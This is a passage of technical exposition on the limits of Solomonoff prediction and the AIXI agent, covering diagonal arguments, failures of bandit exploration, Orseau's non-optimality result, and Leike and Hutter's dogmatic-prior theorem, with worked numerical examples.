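To build the sequence, we run the predictor on the bits so far and find the probability it gives that the next bit is 1. If this is below 1/2, we append a 1, and otherwise we append a 0. Then we repeat with the longer sequence.

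For example, Laplace's rule of succession predicts a 1 with probability (s+1)/(n+2) after seeing s ones in n bits. The construction goes like this.

| Step | Ones so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is the sequence 010101, repeating forever. Laplace's rule never learns this simple pattern, because its predictions depend only on how many zeros and ones have appeared, not on their order.

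The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so the predictor gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. If the predictor is a Bayesian mixture, the hypothesis that generates this sequence must have weight zero, because a positive weight would keep the probability of the first n bits from ever falling below that weight.

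Adding the missing hypothesis would let the predictor learn the original sequence, but the enlarged predictor would also be computable, so the same construction would yield a new sequence that it cannot learn. Solomonoff's M avoids this problem only because no program can run the construction on it.

Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below, although a program can approximate M's probabilities for whole strings this way. Suppose a program could do this for the forecasts. We could then write ones until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, write a 0 instead, and start again. The bound would always pass 1/2 eventually, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable and M learns to predict it. Repeating this would produce a computable sequence in which M infinitely often gives the actual next bit a probability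 below 1/2, which is impossible because M learns to predict every computable sequence. A program can still approach M's forecasts in the limit, but its estimates may move away from the right value before they return, and a later estimate isn't guaranteed to be better.

Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline therefore has to stop the approximation at some point. If the stopping rule is computable, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. This is true even if the computing time grows with the amount of data.

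### The conflict between approximation and convergence

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff's theory answer two familiar objections in conflicting ways. They answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine by saying that different universal priors converge with enough data. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, they reply that we can approximate it. These answers conflict, according to Neth, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

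Let p and p′ be two computable approximations to a universal prior, based on different machines or on different ways of limiting the search for programs. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence. But p may give positive probability to the sequence that p′ excludes. The convergence theorem for ideal universal priors requires both priors to give probability zero to the same events, so it doesn't apply in that case.

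Suppose p′ treats every sequence as tosses of a fair coin, and p puts weight 1/2 on that hypothesis and 1/2 on "all zeros". If the data are all zeros, p becomes practically certain that only zeros will follow, while p′ still gives the next zero probability 1/2 and an endless run of zeros probability 0. They end in maximal disagreement despite seeing the same data, and p gave this outcome probability 1/2 before any data arrived. Neth cites a general theorem published by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart in 2018: if p gives positive probability to an event to which p′ gives probability 0, then p must also give positive probability to the two ending in maximal disagreement.

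We could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. They would then converge, but they would all exclude the same computable sequences from the start. Neth objects that this assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and that Solomonoff's theory set out to avoid such assumptions.

One reply, which Neth credits to an anonymous referee, is that a reasoner holds the ideal Solomonoff prior and uses programs only to estimate and report its probabilities. A disagreement between two programs would then be just a calculation error. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma if anyone could hold an incomputable prior, but finds it plausible that a physical agent, human or artificial, can only represent and act on a computable one.

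A more modest defence uses approximations that include every hypothesis up to some generous limit on program length and computing time, and it doesn't depend on what it takes to hold a prior. By the consistency theorem, any two such approximations converge with probability 1 if both give the truth a positive weight, so they can disagree permanently only if at least one leaves out the truth. If the limits are large enough, a defender can reasonably say that the truths left out will rarely matter in practice.

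This is probably the best reply available, but it gives up universality. The guarantee now covers only the truths on a list that someone has to choose. Sterkenburg points out that the ideal is little help in choosing it, because for any computable prediction method we can find a universal machine and resource limits that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's method. The advice to approximate the ideal is then little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

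## Why an agent that acts can keep a false belief for ever

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast. The agent chooses the action that looks best under the weights it gives its hypotheses, and only the observations that follow can change those weights. If it underrates an action enough to avoid it, it never sees the rewards that would correct the estimate.

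Under the update rule, taking an action changes no weights if all the hypotheses agree about its result. The hypotheses may disagree completely about another action, but their disagreement doesn't affect the weights until the agent takes that action.

### Two arms

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" with unknown rewards. Suppose there are two arms, a safe one that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent gives prior weight p to the hypothesis that the second arm gives 1. Trying that arm once would show the agent which hypothesis is true, and it could return to the safe arm afterwards.

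Let the discount shrink by a factor γ at each step. After normalisation, the first reward makes up a share 1−γ of the value, and all later rewards together make up γ. If the other arm pays 1, the agent that tries it stays there and gets value 1. If it pays 0, the agent loses one step and goes back to 0.5 forever, which is worth γ/2. Trying the arm is therefore worth

p + (1−p)γ/2,

and never trying it is worth 0.5. The agent tries the arm only if p is greater than (1−γ)/(2−γ).

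At γ = 0.9 this threshold is about 0.091. An agent with p = 0.05 values trying the other arm at 0.4775, so it pulls the safe arm. The safe arm pays 0.5, as both hypotheses predicted, so p stays at 0.05 and the agent makes the same choice forever. If the other arm actually pays 1, the agent loses half of the available reward at every step. A predictor that had the same prior but only watched the other arm would have a log loss of 4.3 bits on the first payment and none after that.

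A more patient agent can overcome the bad prior here. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.0099, and the agent with p = 0.05 values trying the arm at 0.520, so it pulls the arm at once and learns the truth. But for every γ below 1, the agent never tries the arm if p is low enough, as with p = 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. A group of people who each act once can behave the same way. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit* (2024) gives an example in which people arrive one after another, choose between two actions with fixed but unknown rewards, and tell everyone after them what they received. The first person takes the action with the higher expected reward. If its actual reward exceeds the other action's expected reward, everyone else copies the choice. Suppose that action gives 0.5, and the other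 gives 0.6 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The other action's expected reward is 0.48, so nobody ever tries it, though it is 80 per cent likely to be better.

### When the agent can't go back

Now suppose that the other arm, if it is bad, also traps the agent, which then receives 0 forever. The agent faces the same choice as at the closed door. Trying the arm is worth p for any γ, so the agent tries it only if p is above 0.5. Patience helped in the first version because a bad arm lost the agent only one step of reward, which matters little in a long future. Patience doesn't help here because a bad arm loses the agent all future reward.

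In intermediate cases, a bad arm gives the agent reward 0 for d steps before the agent can return. Trying the arm is then worth p + (1−p)γ^d/2, and the threshold for p becomes (1−γ^d)/(2−γ^d). For γ = 0.99, the threshold rises with d as follows:

| Steps lost if the arm is bad | Value of p above which the agent tries it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.388 |
| 459 | 0.498 |
| All of them | 0.5 |

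The 459 steps are the effective horizon from the earlier example. A delay that long is almost as bad for this agent as a trap, although the agent does eventually get out.

Refusing to try the arm can be reasonable, because it saves the agent from permanent ruin if the arm really is a trap. But an agent avoiding a real trap has exactly the same history as one avoiding an imaginary trap, so neither can learn from its experience which case it is in.

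### Settling on the worse arm by bad luck

In these examples the agent started with a prior that underrated the better arm. When rewards are random, an agent can settle on the worse arm even if its prior favours neither. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in "A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing" (1974). In the simplest case, a firm can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at either. It learns from each customer only about the price it charged. If the firm follows the policy that maximises its expected discounted profit, it experiments for a while but has a positive probability of settling forever on the less profitable price.

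Suppose an agent knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arm gives 1 or 0 at random, and the agent gives equal weight to the hypotheses that the chance of a 1 is 0.7 and that it is 0.3. As in the earlier coin example, which used the same hypotheses, the odds depend only on how many more ones than zeros the agent has seen. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by the same factor.

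With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep pulling the uncertain arm until it has produced two more zeros than ones. By then the weight on 0.7 has fallen to about 0.155, and the agent switches to the safe arm. It never switches back, because pulling the safe arm gives no evidence about the uncertain one. If the uncertain arm's chance really is 0.7, an agent with a fair prior and an optimal policy still has a probability of (3/7)², or about 18 per cent, of abandoning the better arm for ever.

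A more patient agent waits longer before giving up. With γ = 0.99, it waits until the zeros lead by four and abandons a good arm 3.4 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.999, it waits for a lead of seven and abandons a good arm about 0.27 per cent of the time. It could avoid this error only by never giving up, but then it would lose 0.2 per step forever whenever the arm was bad. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, describe it as well known that if the arms are independent and the decision maker discounts the future, there is always a positive probability of "optimally" settling for a worse arm.

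Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, reduce Rothschild's problem to two customers who arrive in turn. Each values the product at 1 with an unknown probability λ, and otherwise at a lower amount b. The seller learns about λ only by charging more than b, since every customer will buy at b. At a price of 1, only customers who value the product at 1 will buy. If the seller initially considers all values of λ equally likely, their formulas imply that it charges the first customer 1 when b is below 5/9. When b is between 1/2 and 5/9, a price of 1 earns less from the first customer on average than a price of b would, and the seller chooses it only to learn about λ.

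If b is 0.6, the seller charges both customers 0.6 and learns nothing. If λ is in fact 0.9, a price of 1 would bring in 0.9 per customer on average, but the seller gets no evidence of this from its sales.

Learning about prices can also remain incomplete when nothing is random. Loginova and Taylor cite work by Aghion and colleagues (1991) on a monopolist whose demand is deterministic. Guaranteeing that the monopolist eventually learns everything relevant requires strong conditions, such as a profit function that is continuous and quasi-concave, which roughly means it has a single peak. Under conditions like these, the profit at one price is evidence about the profit at others. A universal class has no such restriction, so for any action the agent hasn't tried, the class contains hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen but predict different results from that action.

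### What the agent does learn

An agent does learn to predict the results of its own behaviour. Hutter proved a theorem about this in his 2005 book on AIXI, and Leike later strengthened it. Let V_μ(π) be the true value of policy π from the current history onwards, and let V_ξ(π) be its value according to the agent's mixture. If the agent follows π and the true environment μ has positive prior weight, then with probability 1

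V_ξ(π) − V_μ(π) → 0.

Hutter's version covered only Bayesian mixtures and showed that the difference shrinks on average over possible histories. Leike proved convergence with probability 1 and extended the result to some other learning methods, including one that picks a single hypothesis by balancing its complexity against its fit to the data.

The proof treats the agent as a predictor of its own history. Once the policy π is fixed, the agent and the environment together form a source of sequences. Dominance holds for this source too, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the agent's forecasts about the whole future under π converge to the truth. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's values under the mixture and under the truth differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. The values therefore converge too.

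Researchers call this on-policy value convergence because it concerns only the policy the agent follows. Leike emphasises that V_μ(π) can be far below the best achievable value. The agent with p = 0.05 satisfies the theorem from the first step, since it expects 0.5 and gets 0.5, even though it could get 1.

The theorem does determine the direction of any lasting mistake. Suppose another policy is truly better than the agent's own by an amount δ. A Bayes-optimal agent rates its own policy at least as highly as the alternative, and in the long run it rates its own policy almost correctly. It must therefore underrate the alternative by almost δ or more, and it can do so indefinitely. If the agent had overrated the alternative, it would have adopted it, and the rewards would then have corrected the estimate, though too late to help if the overrated action led into a trap.

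### AIXI stops exploring

An agent can't act optimally before it has learned about its environment, but we might hope that it eventually will. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this goal. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero.

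Both definitions measure the best possible value from the agent's current position, so they don't penalize an agent for having entered a trap. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, showed that it isn't, whatever prior is fixed in advance. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploring against collecting rewards in a principled way.

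A version of Putnam's argument shows that any computable agent fails in some computable environment. The environment gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent chooses and 1 for every other action, so the agent never gets any reward. It is computable because the agent is. The argument doesn't apply to AIXI or M, because neither is computable. Orseau's proof relies instead on the fact that AIXI sometimes stops exploring for good. The step at which it stops is a single number, so it can be written into the environment's program even if no program can work out which number is the right one.

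Leike's proof uses an environment μ with a home state in which the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent at home. The exploring action sends it down a corridor of states that all give no reward and eventually lead back home. If the agent sets out at step t, the corridor is long enough to contain all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount. With discounts of 0.99^t, an agent that sets out at step 100 gets no reward for about 459 steps, and one that sets out at step 10,000 gets none for about 917. The best policy in μ is to stay at home, which has value 1/2.

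Suppose AIXI, acting in μ, explored infinitely often. Whenever it began to explore at step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t. By on-policy value convergence, its estimate of that value would also approach zero at those steps.

But the estimate can't approach zero. Since μ is deterministic and every observation agrees with it, its weight never falls below the prior weight w(μ). Staying at home is worth 1/2 if μ is true and at least 0 otherwise, so the mixture always values it at w(μ)/2 or more. This bound is less than one in two million if w(μ) is 2^(−20), but it is constant. AIXI's policy is the best one according to the mixture, so its estimated value is at least as high. This contradiction means that AIXI never explores again in μ after some step t₀.

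A second environment, ν, is identical to μ until t₀, after which the exploring action pays 1 every time. AIXI has the same history in ν as in μ, so it behaves the same way and never takes the exploring action after t₀. It receives 1/2 at every step when it could receive 1. The gap stays at 1/2 forever, so AIXI fails even the weak criterion, which requires only that the average gap shrink.

AIXI gave the true environment ν a positive weight from the start. Both μ and ν give probability 1 to everything AIXI observes, so the ratio between their weights never changes. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", since the agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that exploring isn't worth the expected loss of reward.

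The proof doesn't require a strange reference machine, only that w(μ) is positive, which is true of every universal prior. Changing the weight may change t₀, and with it the environment in which the agent fails, but no choice of weights removes the problem. Patience doesn't help either, because of the corridor. If exploring took only one step, a growing horizon could make it worthwhile to keep exploring, but in μ the number of steps needed grows along with the horizon, like the 459-step delay in the two-arm example.

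Orseau's second paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), argues that AIXI's behaviour is nevertheless "still the most rational one". This is right given AIXI's prior, because exploring after t₀ would sacrifice nearly all the reward the agent can foresee for what it considers too small a chance of gain. Refusing to explore is correct if μ is true, and the agent has no evidence that could distinguish μ from ν until it explores again. But this justifies the decision only relative to the prior's weights, and is no reason to think those weights are good.

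Bayes-optimal agents do become optimal in some narrower classes of environments. Leike recounts a result by Hutter about Markov decision processes, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit and all its hypotheses have finitely many states and are ergodic, so that it can recover from any mistake. For any such environment, exploring everything to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible share of the growing horizon.

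Both conditions matter. If the horizon stays bounded, a low enough weight can still keep the agent from ever trying the better action, as in the two-arm example with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.005. Without a fixed, finite set of states, the agent can fail as it does in Orseau's environment μ, where it can always get home from the corridor, but the corridor is longer each time.

### The prior first, or the policy first

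Orseau's theorem shows that for any universal prior, there is an environment ν in which the resulting agent falls short. But it doesn't show that any particular prior is bad in environments that matter to anyone. The environment depends on t₀, and the exploring action might start yielding reward only after a trillion steps. An agent could fail in ν and still do well in almost every other environment.

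Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, however foolish, they can construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as its expected future reward doesn't fall too close to zero. A foolish policy may already do badly in very simple environments, so they don't need to tailor one to the agent.

In the two-arm example with γ = 0.9, we can fix either the prior or the policy first. If we fix p = 0.05, we can defeat the agent by making the other arm pay 1. If we instead fix the policy "always pull the safe arm", we can make the agent follow it by choosing any p below 0.091. Fixing the prior first does not always let us defeat the agent in this example. At p = 0.2, the agent tries the other arm straight away, so neither of the two possible environments defeats it for more than one step. Orseau showed that a universal class always contains an environment that defeats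 the agent for longer.

His theorem left open whether AIXI succeeds at more ordinary tasks. Leike and Hutter asked whether it succeeds in every bandit problem, every ergodic Markov decision process, or every task where its actions are predictions of the next symbol in a sequence. They found that, without further assumptions about the reference machine, the answer to all three questions is no.

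## The dogmatic prior: making an agent follow any chosen policy

Leike and Hutter get all three negative answers from the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI expects any departure from a chosen policy to lead to hell. The name fits because such a prior can make the agent follow any computable policy.

Their theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ with lower semicomputable weights, and any number ε above 0, however small. Given these, there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history in which the agent has always acted as π would, if V_ξ(π) is greater than ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′. As before, V_ξ(π) is π's value according to ξ.

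An agent that is Bayes-optimal for ξ′ must take that action, because no other action ties with it. The theorem doesn't require π to be a good policy, so π could be "always do nothing", for example.

### Building the prior

The main ingredient is an environment ν that punishes disobedience. As long as every action matches π, ν gives observations and rewards exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the first mismatch onwards, ν returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does next. In symbols, ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) equals

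- ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) if all the actions match π;
- ξ(e₁…eₖ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₖ₋₁) if the first mismatch is at step k and every observation from then on is blank, with reward 0;
- 0 in all other cases.

This environment is lower semicomputable because a program can approximate ξ from below and check each action against π. The policy π must be computable so that the program can make this check.

The new prior is

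ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

ξ gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so ξ′ does too, although its weights can be smaller by a factor of ε/2. The weights of ξ′ add up to less than 1 when ε is small, which the definition of a universal prior allows.

### Why the agent obeys

Take any history h in which all the agent's actions match π. By construction, ν(h) = ξ(h), so the weight on ν after h is

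½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1+ε).

Because the history cancels out, the weight on ν stays at 1/(1+ε) and the weight on ξ stays at ε/(1+ε) for as long as the agent obeys, whatever it sees.

If the agent keeps following π, its expected rewards are the same under both parts of the mixture, so V_ξ′(π) = V_ξ(π), which is greater than ε by assumption. The best policy that begins with π's action has at least as high a value as π.

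If the agent takes any other action, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. Only the ξ part can then contribute value, and no value exceeds 1, so the departure has value at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Obeying is therefore strictly better, which proves the theorem.

With ε = 0.01, the weight on ν is about 0.990, and departing from π is worth at most about 0.0099. Suppose the expected reward under ξ is 0.02 per step for π and 1 per step, the maximum, for another policy. An agent with prior ξ would switch, but an agent with prior ξ′ stays with π because it values switching at less than 0.01.

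The agent at the closed door made a similar calculation about the risk of a single action. The dogmatic prior attaches such a risk to every action except the one π chooses, at every step, so the agent may never explore.

### Why experience doesn't remove the threat

The agent cannot discover that the threat is empty while it obeys. ν predicts no sign of hell for an obedient agent, so a million steps without one give the agent no reason to lower ν's weight.

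The objection succeeds against a cruder prior. Suppose we put most of the weight on the hypothesis that the agent receives a reward of exactly 0.5 at every step while it obeys, and 0 forever once it disobeys. The first reward of 0.6 would refute this hypothesis, and the agent would no longer have that reason to obey. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by making ν copy the whole of ξ instead of specifying particular rewards. ν and ξ therefore assign the same probability to anything an obedient agent might observe.

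As data accumulate, ξ's forecasts under π approach those of the true environment μ, and so do ν's, because ν copies ξ. The agent in effect comes to believe that it lives in μ, except that departing from π leads to hell. It can learn everything that following π reveals about the world without weakening its belief in that threat.

Disobeying the policy once could be enough to undo the effect of the dogmatic prior. After the agent disobeys, ν assigns probability zero to any reward above 0 and any observation that isn't blank, so seeing either would move all the weight to ξ. The agent would from then on act as if it had started with the original prior. But while the theorem's condition holds, an agent with prior ξ′ never disobeys, because it values doing so at less than ε.

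### Seven bits

We can measure how far the new prior ξ′ is from the old prior ξ by comparing their reference machines, U′ and U. Leike and Hutter calculate that running U on U′ takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 this is 7 bits, so every program for U can be turned into a program for U′ that is at most 7 bits longer.

The mixture in the proof gives ξ a weight of 1/200, which would require an 8-bit codeword, but it leaves almost half of the available weight unused. A machine with a 7-bit codeword for U gives ξ a weight of 1/128 and can give ν all the rest. A departure is then worth at most 1/128, which is still below 0.01.

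In the other direction, a program that runs U′ on U needs about as many bits as a description of U, π and ε, plus a constant. If π is a simple policy such as "do nothing", this program can be short too. Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic machine unnatural, even though the programs in both directions can be short.

The same prior does little harm to a predictor. Since ξ′ is never less than ξ/200, an observer that uses ξ′ while watching someone else act has a total log loss at most log₂ 200 (about 7.6 bits) higher than it would with ξ, however long it watches.

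About 1 of these bits comes from the unused weight, and the observer could avoid it by rescaling its prior. Another 6.7 bits are added if the person it watches then disobeys π and receives a reward, because the observer thought this unlikely. That observation eliminates ν, and afterwards the observer's forecasts match those of ξ.

| ε | Weight on ν while the agent obeys | Extra bits to run U on U′ | Most extra log loss for a predictor, in bits |
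|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 10 | 11.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 20 | 20.9 |

Each further bit roughly halves the expected reward at which the agent might leave π. But the agent's loss can continue at every step forever, whereas the observer's total loss is bounded. While the agent follows π, it makes the same predictions as an agent that follows π with the original prior.

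### When the agent may disobey

The theorem guarantees that the agent follows π only while the value of π under ξ exceeds ε. This value is expected future reward, so the guarantee still applies after a low reward if high enough rewards are expected soon. It no longer applies, even after a high reward, if no further reward is expected.

The agent may also keep following π when π's value falls below ε. The value of leaving is exactly ε/(1+ε) times the value under ξ of the best policy from then on. If ε is 0.01 and the best alternative has value 0.5 under ξ, leaving is worth just under 0.005, so the agent still follows π when π is worth 0.006.

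For example, let γ = 0.99, and suppose that π brings a reward of 1 every hundredth step and nothing in between. Once the agent has learned this pattern, the value of π under ξ is about 0.0158 just before a reward and about 0.0058 just after one. If the agent expects 0.9 from the best alternative, leaving is worth about 0.0089, so it collects a reward and then leaves. If it expects 0.5, it stays.

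If the true environment is deterministic and computable and π never yields any reward in it, the agent eventually deviates from π. If it followed π forever, the value it expects from π would shrink to zero by on-policy value convergence. But ξ also contains an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and gives reward 1 at every step after the agent deviates. As in the corridor proof, this environment's weight does not shrink, so the value of deviating stays above some fixed positive number and eventually exceeds the value of following π.

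To make an agent follow π forever in a particular environment, we therefore need π to earn some reward there and ε to be small enough. Suppose the true environment μ is deterministic, ξ gives it a weight of 2^(−20), and following π in μ always has a value of at least 1/3. The weight of μ never falls, so the value of π under ξ is always at least 2^(−20)/3, or about 3.2 × 10^(−7). With ε = 3 × 10^(−7), the agent follows π from the first step and never stops. The interpreter for this prior takes 22 bits.

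If μ is stochastic, an unlucky run of observations can reduce its weight, but the probability that the weight ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 per cent. Making ε a hundred times smaller, which takes about 7 more bits, therefore keeps the agent following the chosen policy for ever with probability at least 99 per cent.

### The first few hundred steps are enough

The choice of ε above depended on the environment. Leike and Hutter also prove a version that holds for all environments at once, including incomputable ones. For any computable policy π and any ε above 0, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI's value from the first step differs from π's by less than ε in every environment.

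Discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless. If two policies take the same actions for the first k steps, their values can differ by at most the share of the total discount that comes after step k. With γ = 0.99, this difference is within ε = 0.01 when k = 459, the effective horizon from the earlier example. So a dogmatic prior only has to keep the agent on the chosen policy for the first 459 steps.

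The sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite, so there are finitely many histories of up to 459 steps. After each of them, the expected future reward of π under ξ is positive, because some environment in the class reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. We can therefore choose a second positive number ε′ that is smaller than all these expected rewards. The dogmatic prior built with ε′ makes the agent follow π for the first 459 steps, whatever happens.

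This ε′ may have to be tiny. If each observation with its reward carries one bit, an environment that reproduces a given history needs a program of roughly 459 bits, plus some overhead that depends on the machine. Its weight is then somewhat below 2^(−459), and the new machine might need an interpreter a little longer than 459 bits. A passive predictor would lose at most a similar number of bits in total over an infinite future.

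The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. For any policy, some universal mixture makes that policy's action the only optimal one at each of the m steps. The policy needn't be computable, because a program can store its actions for m steps in a finite table.

### Prediction tasks, loops and bandits

Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to three tasks at which we might expect any competent learner to succeed. The first is predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 otherwise. They take a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong. Under the dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

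Suppose the sequence is all zeros and π answers 1, 1, 0, repeating forever. With γ = 0.99, following π always has a value between 0.330 and 0.337, far above 0.01. The agent soon becomes nearly certain that its next answer of 1 will be wrong, but it gives that answer anyway because it expects hell if it answers 0. A predictor with the same prior would learn the sequence with at most about 7.6 bits more log loss than under the original prior.

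In the second task, a Markov decision process, the dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop with a nonzero expected reward. In the third, a bandit problem, it can keep AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. If one arm always pays 0.02 and the other always pays 1, a dogmatic prior with a small enough ε makes the agent pull the first arm forever and earn 0.98 less than it could at every step. Being more patient doesn't help the agent, just as it didn't with the earlier arm that might be a trap.

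### An agent that cares only about the next reward

Hutter's 2005 book shows, however, that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is always 1, so that it considers only the next reward. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". This explanation is incomplete because the environment ν already gives a reward of 0 at the step where the agent departs, and even an agent with a horizon of 1 takes that part of the threat into account.

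The theorem's condition explains the exception better. With a horizon of 1, the value of π is the probability that its next answer is correct. Once ξ has learned that the sequence is all zeros, this value is close to 1 when π answers 0 and close to 0 when π answers 1. So the value drops below ε exactly at the steps where π is wrong, and the guarantee doesn't hold at those steps.

With ε = 0.01, the agent disobeys as soon as ξ gives π's answer a probability below 1/102. It then answers correctly and receives a reward of 1, which is impossible under ν, so the threat disappears for good. For an agent with a longer horizon, the later correct answer in each group of three keeps the value of π above ε even when the next answer is wrong.

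The agent can abandon the policy even when its horizon is longer than 1. The policy that answers 1, 1, 0 has its lowest value, γ²/(1+γ+γ²), just after a correct answer. With ε = 0.01, the agent abandons this policy if γ is below about 0.105. For any γ above 0, the lowest value is also above 0, so a small enough ε would keep the agent on the policy. Every dogmatic prior fails when γ = 0, and this is the only such case.

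No universal prior can make an agent with a horizon of 1 fail forever at predicting a computable sequence of bits. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment, which rewards the correct answer. Whenever the agent answers wrongly, it expected at least as much reward from that answer as from the other. The hypotheses that wrongly predicted a reward then together lose at least w of the original weight. The agent can therefore give fewer than 1/w wrong answers before no such weight is left.

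For w = 2^(−20), the agent can make at most about a million errors, compared with 20 for the predictor in the halving argument. The agent's limit is higher because it chooses by expected reward, and its hypotheses can disagree about what a wrong answer would have earned. The number of errors is still finite, which isn't guaranteed for agents that look further ahead.

### Other Bayesian agents

The proof above works only if the class of hypotheses contains ν, which copies the whole mixture ξ. The class of all lower semicomputable environments contains ν. Smaller classes usually don't contain their own mixtures, so the proof doesn't apply to an agent with, for example, a short list of hypotheses.

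Leike gives a version in his thesis that avoids this requirement. For each environment ν in the class, he defines a punishing twin ρ_ν, which behaves like ν while the agent follows π and sends it to hell after any departure. He then moves most of the prior weight of each environment to its twin. If ρ is the average of all the twins under the old weights, the new mixture is

ξ′ = εξ + (1−ε)ρ.

An environment and its twin give the same probability to everything an obedient agent sees, so the data can't shift weight between them. The agent still learns as usual, because the data can shift weight between different pairs. The total weight on the twins stays at 1−ε. Following π is worth V_ξ(π), as before, and any departure is worth at most ε.

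A small example has three hypotheses. The agent repeatedly pulls one of two arms, and π always pulls the left arm, which always gives a reward of 0.5. The right arm always gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and neither environment has a trap. Because they differ only in the right arm, they have the same twin. The prior gives this twin a weight of 0.99 and each original 0.005. With γ = 0.99, trying the right arm is worth about 0.0075, so the agent pulls the left arm forever. If the prior instead gave each original a weight of 1/2 and the twin none, trying the right arm would be worth about 0.75.

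Leike concludes that the problem extends beyond AIXI. Any Bayesian agent is vulnerable to dogmatic priors if its hypotheses include environments from which it can't recover and we can choose the weights freely. The construction works only if the class contains the punishing twins, since a prior can't put weight on a hypothesis outside the class.

The earlier exception for ergodic Markov decision processes still holds because none of the agent's hypotheses there contains a hell. The restriction has to apply to the agent's hypotheses, because an agent in an environment without traps is still vulnerable if it also considers environments with traps, as AIXI does when it faces a simple bandit problem.

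### A demonstration in a gridworld

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes software that runs approximate versions of these agents in a web browser, and one of its experiments uses a dogmatic prior. The agent starts in the corner of a maze of square tiles. The maze has no traps, but the agent's prior gives a high probability, less than 1, to the tiles next to it being traps.

The agent loses 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, but it would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap. It waits for the whole run and never collects a positive reward. As in the closed-door example, waiting gives it no evidence that could change its beliefs.

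He doesn't list separate settings for this experiment. His usual set-up is a 10 by 10 grid with one tile that gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step, a run of 200 steps, and γ = 0.99. The agent can't compute the best action exactly, so it makes an estimate from 600 simulated futures of 6 steps each. An agent that waits for all 200 steps loses 1 point per step, or 200 points, while an agent standing on the reward tile would gain an average of 75 points per step.

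With these numbers, moving would be worth less than waiting whenever the probability of a trap was above 95 per cent, even if a safe first step led directly to the reward tile. The reward tile is actually further away, so a lower probability would also keep the agent in its corner.

Aslanides chose the prior to produce this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a prior chosen for other reasons would do the same. It shows that the effect doesn't depend on an incomputable mixture or perfect planning. The agent has a limited set of hypotheses and looks only a few steps ahead, yet it never takes the one step that would reveal that the adjacent square is safe.

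## Why optimality under a universal prior guarantees little

An agent whose dogmatic prior makes it pull the worse arm forever is still Bayes-optimal. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, state that AIXI's optimality for its own prior follows directly from its definition, which requires only that the prior be universal. Which policies count as optimal therefore depends on the choice of universal prior. The dogmatic prior makes one arbitrary policy optimal, while another universal prior makes every policy optimal.

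### A prior under which all policies tie

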